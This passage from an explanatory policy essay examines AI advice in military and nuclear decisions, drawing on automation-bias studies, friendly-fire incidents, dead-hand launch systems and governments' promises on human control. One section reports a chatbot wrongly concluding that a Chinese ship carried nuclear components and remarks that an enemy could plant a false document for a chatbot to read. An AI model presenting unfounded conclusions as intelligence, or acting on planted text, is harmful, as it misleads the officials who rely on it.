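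- **Freedom to refuse**, so that saying no really stops the action and does not end the person's career.

Having some of these does not make up for lacking another. A leader with an hour to spare but nothing to read except the AI's summary has no grounds for disagreeing with it. An officer whose radar contradicts the AI cannot hold back an alert if standing orders require every alert above a certain score to go up the chain of command.

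### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people miss something because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's output when other evidence shows that the output is wrong. In a warning centre, the first error would lead to a missed attack and the second to a false alarm.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports two kinds of error among 80 students who monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid. The aid failed to mention certain events, and students who had it responded to only 59% of these, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about two-thirds of the time, although their other instruments showed that the instructions were wrong and the researchers had told them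 that those instruments were always right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made its suggestion right or wrong at random.

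Participants who received a suggestion changed their answer 23% of the time. A random suggestion would contradict them in about half the rounds, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would feel confident without recognising its limits. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice fits that prediction:

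| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Changing an answer is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it is right to change when the advice is correct. Horowitz and Kahn also checked whether the changes improved the answers. Among participants who had done badly during practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the changes did, roughly the same as if they had switched blindly. The figure rose to nearly 70% for those with the most background in AI.

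In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. A trained officer might resist the advice better, because the participants had little judgement of their own to set against it. AI was also not always the more persuasive adviser, as participants followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser was extensively tested.

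Experts are also susceptible to bad advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans after seeing a grade that supposedly came from AI. The table shows how often they gave the correct grade.

| Radiologist | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
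| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Some of those scans may have been hard to grade even without advice, so the AI may not have caused all of these errors. In *Automation Bias*, a review of mostly medical research, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) made the fairer comparison with decisions made without computer advice, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

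Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to find or more convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

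None of the participants were missile-warning officers, who work in teams and follow strict procedures. The experiments show that a competent person's approval is not enough to make bad advice harmless, but not how often a warning centre would accept such advice.

### Why people rely on reliable machines

Much of this reliance is sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI adviser is wrong in 1% of cases, and that a reviewer rejects 80% of its bad recommendations but also 5% of its good ones. In 10,000 cases, the AI alone would make 100 mistakes. With the reviewer, 20 bad recommendations would get through and 495 good ones would fail, for a total of 515. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

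*share of bad advice rejected ÷ share of good advice rejected > number of good recommendations ÷ number of bad ones*

Here the left side is 16 and the right side is 99, so an operator who nearly always accepts a reliable machine's advice may make fewer mistakes than one who thinks hard about each case.

But one kind of mistake can be worse than the other. If accepting a false warning could start a nuclear war and rejecting a true one would only delay retaliation, it may be worth rejecting 495 true warnings to cut the number of false ones accepted from 100 to 20. Human review is therefore most valuable before an irreversible act. It is less valuable in short-range missile defence, where rejecting a true warning may let a missile through.

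A machine's reliability also makes its remaining errors harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer whose AI adviser makes a serious error once a year is looking for something much rarer than that.

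### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they also lacked the wider information that other units had. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

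Ten days later, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare and not knowing that the order would cause a launch. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and it killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It also calculated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise four false alarms for each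 real one. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt any single alarm, but doubt would have helped only if they had time and another source of information.

### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that the plane was descending towards them and had sent a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

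*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. He concluded that if the captain had relied only on the combat system, he might not have fired. Human judgement made the outcome worse in this case, and a machine adviser that clearly reported "climbing, civilian code" might have saved the aircraft. But the captain would have had to believe it over his own crew, who were telling him the opposite.

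Better equipment has not eliminated such errors. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing another. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer in the strike group. He saw friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an incoming anti-ship missile. That information could have stopped the shooting, but it did not reach the cruiser in time.

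### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, bad advice from a language model almost led to a military operation against a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the case on CNN in September. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

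The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, without adding any evidence, and the report circulated within the military. Readers are used to such reports coming from analysts who have weighed their sources, and the familiar format apparently made this one look like ordinary intelligence.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and called the operation off.

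All the sources for this story are unnamed, and some details have fewer sources than others. In the CNN article, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), four people described the episode and the plan to intercept. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one person and is a judgement about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of it. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious the mistake was.

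Nobody has alleged hacking. The case is evidence of ordinary error, but it also suggests that an enemy could cause a similar error with little effort if it could plant a false document where a chatbot would read it.

People found the error and nobody boarded the ship, so it is fair to say the safeguard worked. But they found it late, after several people had apparently accepted the report. They also had more time than a nuclear warning would allow, since a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean and a missile takes half an hour. Nor can we tell from this case how many false reports go unnoticed. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that, according to American officials, different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. Schuler reports that there is no single standard for verifying the tools'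 output.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed it to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 182 dead. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so every account of what AI contributed relies on leaks, preliminary findings or the judgement of outsiders.

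Most accounts agree that the United States used outdated intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

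Accounts differ on AI's role in this error. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, recommended the site for attack. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted its recommendations too much. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others blame the human analysts who built the target lists and say AI would probably not have made the same mistake. Just Security reports that officials thought it unlikely that AI caused the error.

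These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Semafor's sources explain how the school got onto the target list and Bloomberg's explain why nobody took it off. If both are right, people made the original error, and the software passed it on and made it seem more authoritative. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly says that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system misidentified the school.

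David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, which fits Bloomberg's account. Even if so, that person may not have been able to catch the error. Military Times reports that lawmakers asked a more relevant question: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" A reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with the official database would have found the same outdated label in both, because both relied on one old record. The match would have seemed to confirm the target.

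Reviewers may also have had little time. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That pace doesn't show how long each target was reviewed, because many people worked at once and had prepared lists before the war. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut some work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

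Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed them up if it simply copies current military tasks. This seems the best-supported lesson of Minab so far. The strike is only weak evidence that AI identifies targets worse than people do, because people had already misidentified this one.

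### What could improve the check

Training helps, but only to a limited extent. The doctors in Pakistan had recently completed a course on AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. There was no untrained group for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the course helped. Letting people experience the machine's failures may work better than telling them about those failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with a computer adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its recommendations more carefully, though this did not guarantee that they would reject a false one. Exercises for warning officers could include false AI assessments, provided that nobody could mistake exercise data for live data, as people at NORAD did in 1979.

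Another remedy is to show how uncertain the machine is. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty pilots deal with simulated ice on their aircraft. Those who saw a continuously updated measure of the computer's confidence stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working.

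The stated uncertainty has to be accurate, though, and nobody has records of real nuclear attacks to check it against. It also has to be repeated each time the conclusion is passed on. The chatbot's conclusion about the Chinese ship became a standard report whose readers did not know that AI was involved. Requiring every report to identify conclusions that came from AI and link to the original evidence would take little effort, and would have given those readers a reason to check sooner.

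People can also record their own assessment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment with 199 participants to test several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

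This method makes people more independent but may also make them stubborn. Stubbornness would do less harm in nuclear warning than in short-range missile defence. Instead of adding a step for each officer, a warning centre could split the work between two teams, one of which never sees the AI's output. That team would need its own feed from the sensors. If the teams disagreed, commanders would know they needed more evidence.

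More time is probably the most useful remedy because it makes the others possible, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, where they had less time and could see less of the aircraft. Because both conditions changed together, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the time limit. More time also seems to leave some errors in place, since the outdated entry in the Minab case went uncorrected for years. Extra minutes help when people use them to consult a source that does not depend on the machine, such as a second radar, a satellite in another orbit or a telephone call to the other government.

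## Should a machine ever respond to an attack on its own?

If a missile will hit a ship in thirty seconds, the crew has no time to consult a second source, and probably only a machine can fire at it in time. Lack of time is a much weaker justification for other automatic responses.

| Automatic response | Time available | Harm if it is a mistake | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | Seconds to a few minutes | A wasted interceptor, or a dead aircrew | No, but the harm usually stops there |
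| Blocking a cyberattack | Seconds to minutes | Loss of a service | Usually, within hours |
| Striking back at a cyberattacker | Days or more in most cases | Damage to an innocent party, perhaps in another country | Only partly |
| Nuclear retaliation | Minutes for missiles in silos, much longer for submarines | Millions of deaths and probably a nuclear reply | No |

### Shooting down missiles

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. If the antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile is flying 5 metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, and at 900 metres a second it arrives in about 30 seconds. In that time, the crew would have to notice it, identify it, get permission and fire, and do the same for every other missile in the salvo.

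Navies have therefore used automatic modes for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can search for a missile, track it and fire without further human action. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In February 1991, the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack. The gun fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy. Several rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody died.

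The automatic mode is tolerable because its job is narrow. Few things besides weapons fly fast and low straight at a warship, the gun reaches only a mile or so, and the captain can turn the mode off when friendly aircraft are near. The same mode is more dangerous in a longer-range system, which shares the sky with far more aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003.

Interceptors in orbit would push automation much further. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025, includes plans for satellites that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Each interceptor circles the Earth, so a country needs enough of them to have one within reach of a launch site at all times. The distance an interceptor can cover depends on its flight time, and the area it can guard depends on the square of that distance:

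*interceptors needed are proportional to 1 ÷ (flight time)²*

Suppose that the enemy missile's engine burns for four minutes and the defence needs 90 seconds to detect the launch and calculate a course. That leaves an interceptor 150 seconds to reach the missile before its engine burns out. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, only 120 seconds remain and the country needs 56% more interceptors. If approval takes a full minute, it needs almost three times as many as it would with no delay. Keeping a person in the loop therefore requires more satellites, and the increase is larger for missiles that burn out faster.

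Hitting a missile kills nobody directly, and an automatic interception could prevent escalation, because a government that has lost no city is under less pressure to retaliate. But in the first minutes of flight, a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can look much like a missile. If an American orbital system fired automatically at a Russian or Chinese space launch, it would use force over that country's territory before any American leader knew. Interceptors that can reach missiles may also be able to reach satellites, so the other side might mistake an interceptor being fired for the start of an attack on its warning satellites. In a crisis, it would have a reason to destroy the interceptors first.

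### Countering a cyberattack

Automatic blocking is the easiest automatic response to defend because people can easily reverse it. The exception is blocking that cuts off a system people cannot do without for even a few minutes, such as a hospital's network or a missile-warning feed.

Striking back is much riskier because the attack may not come from where it seems to. Hackers commonly work through computers they have hijacked, so a program that hit the source of the hostile traffic might disable a clinic that didn't know its computers had been hijacked. In 2014, Edward Snowden, who had leaked the National Security Agency's secrets, told the magazine *Wired* that the agency was developing a program, MonsterMind, that could strike back on its own. He feared that attackers would route their traffic through third countries. The agency did not confirm his account.

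Hackers can also plant evidence against somebody else. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software shut down the organisers' computers. It contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found they were forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An automatic counterstrike based on those traces would have hit North Korea.

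Software that identified the attacker correctly 95% of the time and struck back 1,000 times a year would hit 50 innocent parties, and an enemy who learned how it worked could raise that number or choose the victims. Striking back seldom gains much, because cutting the connection generally stops the damage just as quickly. The strongest case for automatic action outside one's own network is shutting down a server that is directing an attack in progress, but even then a government can often ask the company that runs the server to do it.

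### Why a machine might deter a nuclear attack

Supporters of automatic nuclear retaliation do not expect it to save anyone after a war has begun. They want it to prevent the war, by the following argument:

1. An enemy will not attack if it expects retaliation to cost more than it would gain.
2. After a surprise attack, the victim's leaders may see little point in retaliating. Their country is already in ruins, and firing back may bring a second strike.
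3. They may also be dead, or cut off from their forces.
4. An enemy that counts on either of these may therefore risk an attack.
5. A machine that retaliates regardless takes away both hopes, as long as the enemy knows about it and believes that nobody will turn it off.

The concern behind the third step dates from the Cold War. Blair (2014) wrote that neither superpower could safely wait until after an attack to retaliate, because its command system was even more fragile than people knew. Declassified American studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders. Nobody could then order the surviving missiles to fire.

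The second step is about credibility. Strategists often compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system is supposed to put the same pressure on a government's opponent to back down. But this works only for the first side to do it, because if both sides automate, neither can back down.

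How much does extra certainty add? The first step can be written as a condition:

*an enemy holds back if chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > gain from attacking*

In a simple example, an enemy would gain 10 points from striking first and lose 100 from nuclear retaliation, so it holds back if it sees more than a 10% chance of retaliation. If it thinks the victim's leaders have a 50% chance of surviving in command and a 60% chance of firing if they do, it sees a 30% chance of retaliation, which is already enough to deter it. A machine that raised the chance to 95% would not change its decision. But if the enemy is convinced that war is coming anyway, so that striking first is worth 50 points, 30% no longer deters it and 95% does. The machine therefore matters mainly against a desperate or frightened enemy, which is also the kind most likely to react rashly to an automatic system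 aimed at it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the only known system of this type, Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which entered service around 1985. By most accounts it is normally off, and a senior official would activate it in a crisis. It then uses sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on home soil. If it detects one, it checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it waits for a set period of between about 15 minutes and an hour. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear, it shuts down, on the premise that somebody is still in charge. If the links have failed, it passes the authority to launch to a crew in a protected bunker. The crew can send up command rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining forces.

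Sources differ on how much of this needs a person. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the journalist Nicholas Thompson's reporting, describes a single man with a launch button, while other accounts describe three duty officers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (National Security Archive, 2009) made public interviews conducted for a Pentagon contractor. In them, one general described a system that would launch every missile automatically, but another said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. More recent accounts mostly agree that people make the final decision.

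Those people would be a weak check by the standards for any human reviewer. They would have some time, but they would know only that sensors had detected explosions and that nobody was answering the telephone. They would still matter, because a person might hesitate when told to end the world and a software fault alone could not launch anything.

Perimeter is also poor evidence for the argument about credibility, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), explains the secrecy by saying that Soviet officials worried the Americans would disable it, but that they had also built it "to deter themselves". A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Used this way, partial automation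 makes a launch on a false alarm less likely.

In 2009, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that Perimeter was still in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised it, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. In the same interview, he warned that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have "no choice" but to plan for striking first. Even a modernised Perimeter needs enough surviving missiles to command, so it cannot relieve the pressure to strike first on a government that expects to lose most of its missiles.

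### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the time to decide on a response is shrinking. A missile from a submarine takes about 15 minutes to reach the United States. An engineer they quote says that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit six minutes after launch. They suggest that a President decide in peacetime how to answer various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

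They say this goes well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment". The two designs differ even more in what triggers them. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a dead telephone line, while the American machine would launch on warning, with the incoming weapons still in flight. A false alarm like those NORAD and Petrov dealt with could therefore be enough to start a war.

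*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) added detail to the proposal. In manual mode, the machine would show the President whichever of his earlier choices best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice. A President in a crisis could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they did not.

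Lowther and McGiffin say this "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority", since the President has picked every response beforehand. But the machine would still decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it matched, and those judgements have gone wrong in the past. Requiring several algorithms to agree would remove some errors, but fewer than it seems if they all learned from the same simulations or read the same sensors. If they disagreed, the President would have to decide with even less time left. The manual mode is easier to defend, because a President who had thought through the options in peacetime would be better prepared than one seeing them for the first time, and that preparation would not require AI.

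A reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster" and said the pair were too optimistic about automation. The pair acknowledge some of the difficulty, noting that a program can learn the board game Go by playing itself over and over, but it can't practice nuclear war that way.

### Do automated threats work? The experiments

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the argument about credibility on people in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft.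 Western intelligence confirms that the AI system is on.

They ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 more did the same, but both versions left out a sentence stating outright whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

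| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Rose by 12.3 percentage points | Rose | No significant change |
| Willingness to back down | Rose | No significant change | Rose |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Rose by more than 13 points | Rose | No significant change |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. Still, between 42% and 47% favoured defying him in every version. Automation did not make people see Russia as significantly more threatening or want more military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is because any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed those answers close to their limits.

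The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. Automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line, although they did not think a launch significantly more likely. An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), puts their average estimate of the chance of a launch at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the machine in control. If automation worked by making the threat more believable, the second figure should have been clearly higher. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unprecedented threat.

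The draft also includes a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, for which the MPs' estimate was 34.3%. Most of the rise therefore came from making the threat explicit, and automating it added very little. On a seven-point scale, opposition to crossing the line rose by 0.39 with the explicit threat and by a further 0.18 with automation.

The real effect could well be smaller. Readers had to accept that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a secret off switch. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding with real cities at risk. In addition, the threat in the scenario protects an invasion. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this offensive use with Perimeter, which was for retaliation only. The experiments are therefore some evidence that an aggressor could benefit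 from automation, but they do not directly test whether a machine would deter a nuclear attack on the country that owned it.

### Deterrence against accident and hacking

A government weighing an automatic launch system has to compare the attacks it would prevent with the wars it would start:

*loss avoided per year = chance of an attack × share of attacks the machine deters × harm of an attack*

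*loss added per year = chance of a mistaken or hacked launch × harm of that launch*

A wrongful launch or an attack would probably end in a full nuclear exchange, so we can treat the two harms as equal. The machine is worth having only if it prevents attacks more often than it launches wrongly. The figures are invented to show how much the answer depends on the first two assumptions.

| Chance of attack per year without the machine | Share of those attacks it deters | The machine must launch wrongly less than once in |
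|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 200 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 years |

A supporter has to believe roughly what the first row assumes, that attack is fairly likely, that existing forces leave half of the danger undeterred, and that the machine is reliable. An opponent can accept that the machine deters some attacks and still reject it, because nobody could show that it met even the second row's standard of reliability. Engineers would need about 30,000 years of faultless running to be 95% confident that it did.

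The standard has to cover deliberate interference as well as accidents. Any way of hacking a warning system would also work against a launch system that relied on it, and an intruder could try to trigger the launch system or disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which many players who discovered a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. A launch system meant to deter an attack might therefore encourage one if an enemy thinks it can disable the system.

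Turning the machine on only in a crisis, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, would cut the hours in which it could fail. But sensor data would be most confusing and hackers most motivated during those hours, so a comparison of the risks with and without the machine would have to use crisis figures for both.

Perimeter does better in this comparison than the American proposal. A false warning alone cannot trigger it, because it also requires signs of explosions, a loss of communication and action by a crew. It is still not safe, and RAND treats Perimeter falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. If Perimeter persuades leaders to wait instead of launching on a doubtful alarm, it has a benefit that the sum leaves out, but the United States could get the same benefit from its submarines. A discussion on ChinaTalk similarly concluded that Russia needs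 an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

### Relieving the time pressure

Lowther and McGiffin list three alternatives to an automated response. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, with missiles on trucks and trains as well as in submarines. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its enemies, leaving them equally short of time, and hope that this drove everyone to negotiate. Planning to strike first would make nuclear war depend on intelligence forecasts like those of the KGB's RYaN, which failed badly. Stationing missiles close to Russia and China would give them the same reasons to automate.

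They object to the first because it means accepting many American deaths before responding. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either. A counterstrike cannot stop warheads already on their way, and could save lives only by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. If the purpose is to guarantee punishment, a submarine can still retaliate a day later.

If command is as fragile as Blair argues, surviving weapons need surviving people to direct them. Governments can arrange this without a machine in several ways. Russia has been building a command post to withstand a nuclear attack, and The Moscow Times (2020) reports that Putin wanted further upgrades to the command system, however modern it already was. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. British prime ministers write sealed letters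 telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The danger of such delegation is that an officer might fire without good reason, but an officer can also notice that the situation makes no sense.

A government whose nuclear forces and command could survive an attack could give up launch on warning. The President would no longer have to decide within seven minutes whether a warning was real, and officials would have had hours to identify the false alarms in this history. The drawback is that an enemy could destroy the missiles in their silos. Strategists who think those missiles add a lot to deterrence consider that loss too great, while those who think submarines are enough would consider it small. A country with few or no submarines has a harder choice and might have to rely on mobile missiles.

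This alternative could weaken if submarines became easier to find, and ChinaTalk's guests also discussed whether AI might eventually make them detectable throughout the oceans. If it did, countries would have reason to invest in hiding and dispersing their forces long before they had reason to automate them. Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in July 2025, a year before the Vatican meeting, wanted governments to allow more time for decisions. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that they also wanted any decision to use nuclear force to require at least two people. A two-person rule would slow a launch slightly, but the delay would matter little to a country that had stopped planning to launch on warning.

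## What have governments promised, and what do the promises leave out?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording has differed each time, and it determines whether the promise covers only the launch decision or also the warnings and advice that lead to it.

### Promises by the nuclear-armed states

The broadest wording is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France and Britain have used nearly the same wording. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes their promise to maintain "human control and involvement" in such actions.

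This formula covers all five tasks, from detecting an attack to carrying out the order, because missile warnings and recommendations both inform a President. But governments that use it have promised only to involve people in those tasks, not to keep AI out of them. An officer who approved every alert the software produced might satisfy it. The formula also doesn't define which actions are "critical".

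The United States has been inconsistent about asking other countries to accept the formula. It included the formula in a February 2023 declaration on military AI that it invited others to join, but removed it from the final version that November. About sixty countries endorsed similar words at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not. At the next summit in the series, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

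China made its own promise on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check that either side was keeping to it. It is also much narrower than the 2022 formula, because it covers only deciding, one of the five tasks.

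The General Assembly took note of these statements by four countries and urged others to make similar ones. It recorded no such promise from Russia, which still has Perimeter, or from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Since 2022, North Korean law has instead provided for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not mention a machine, so this may mean that officers would follow orders given in advance.

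### American law

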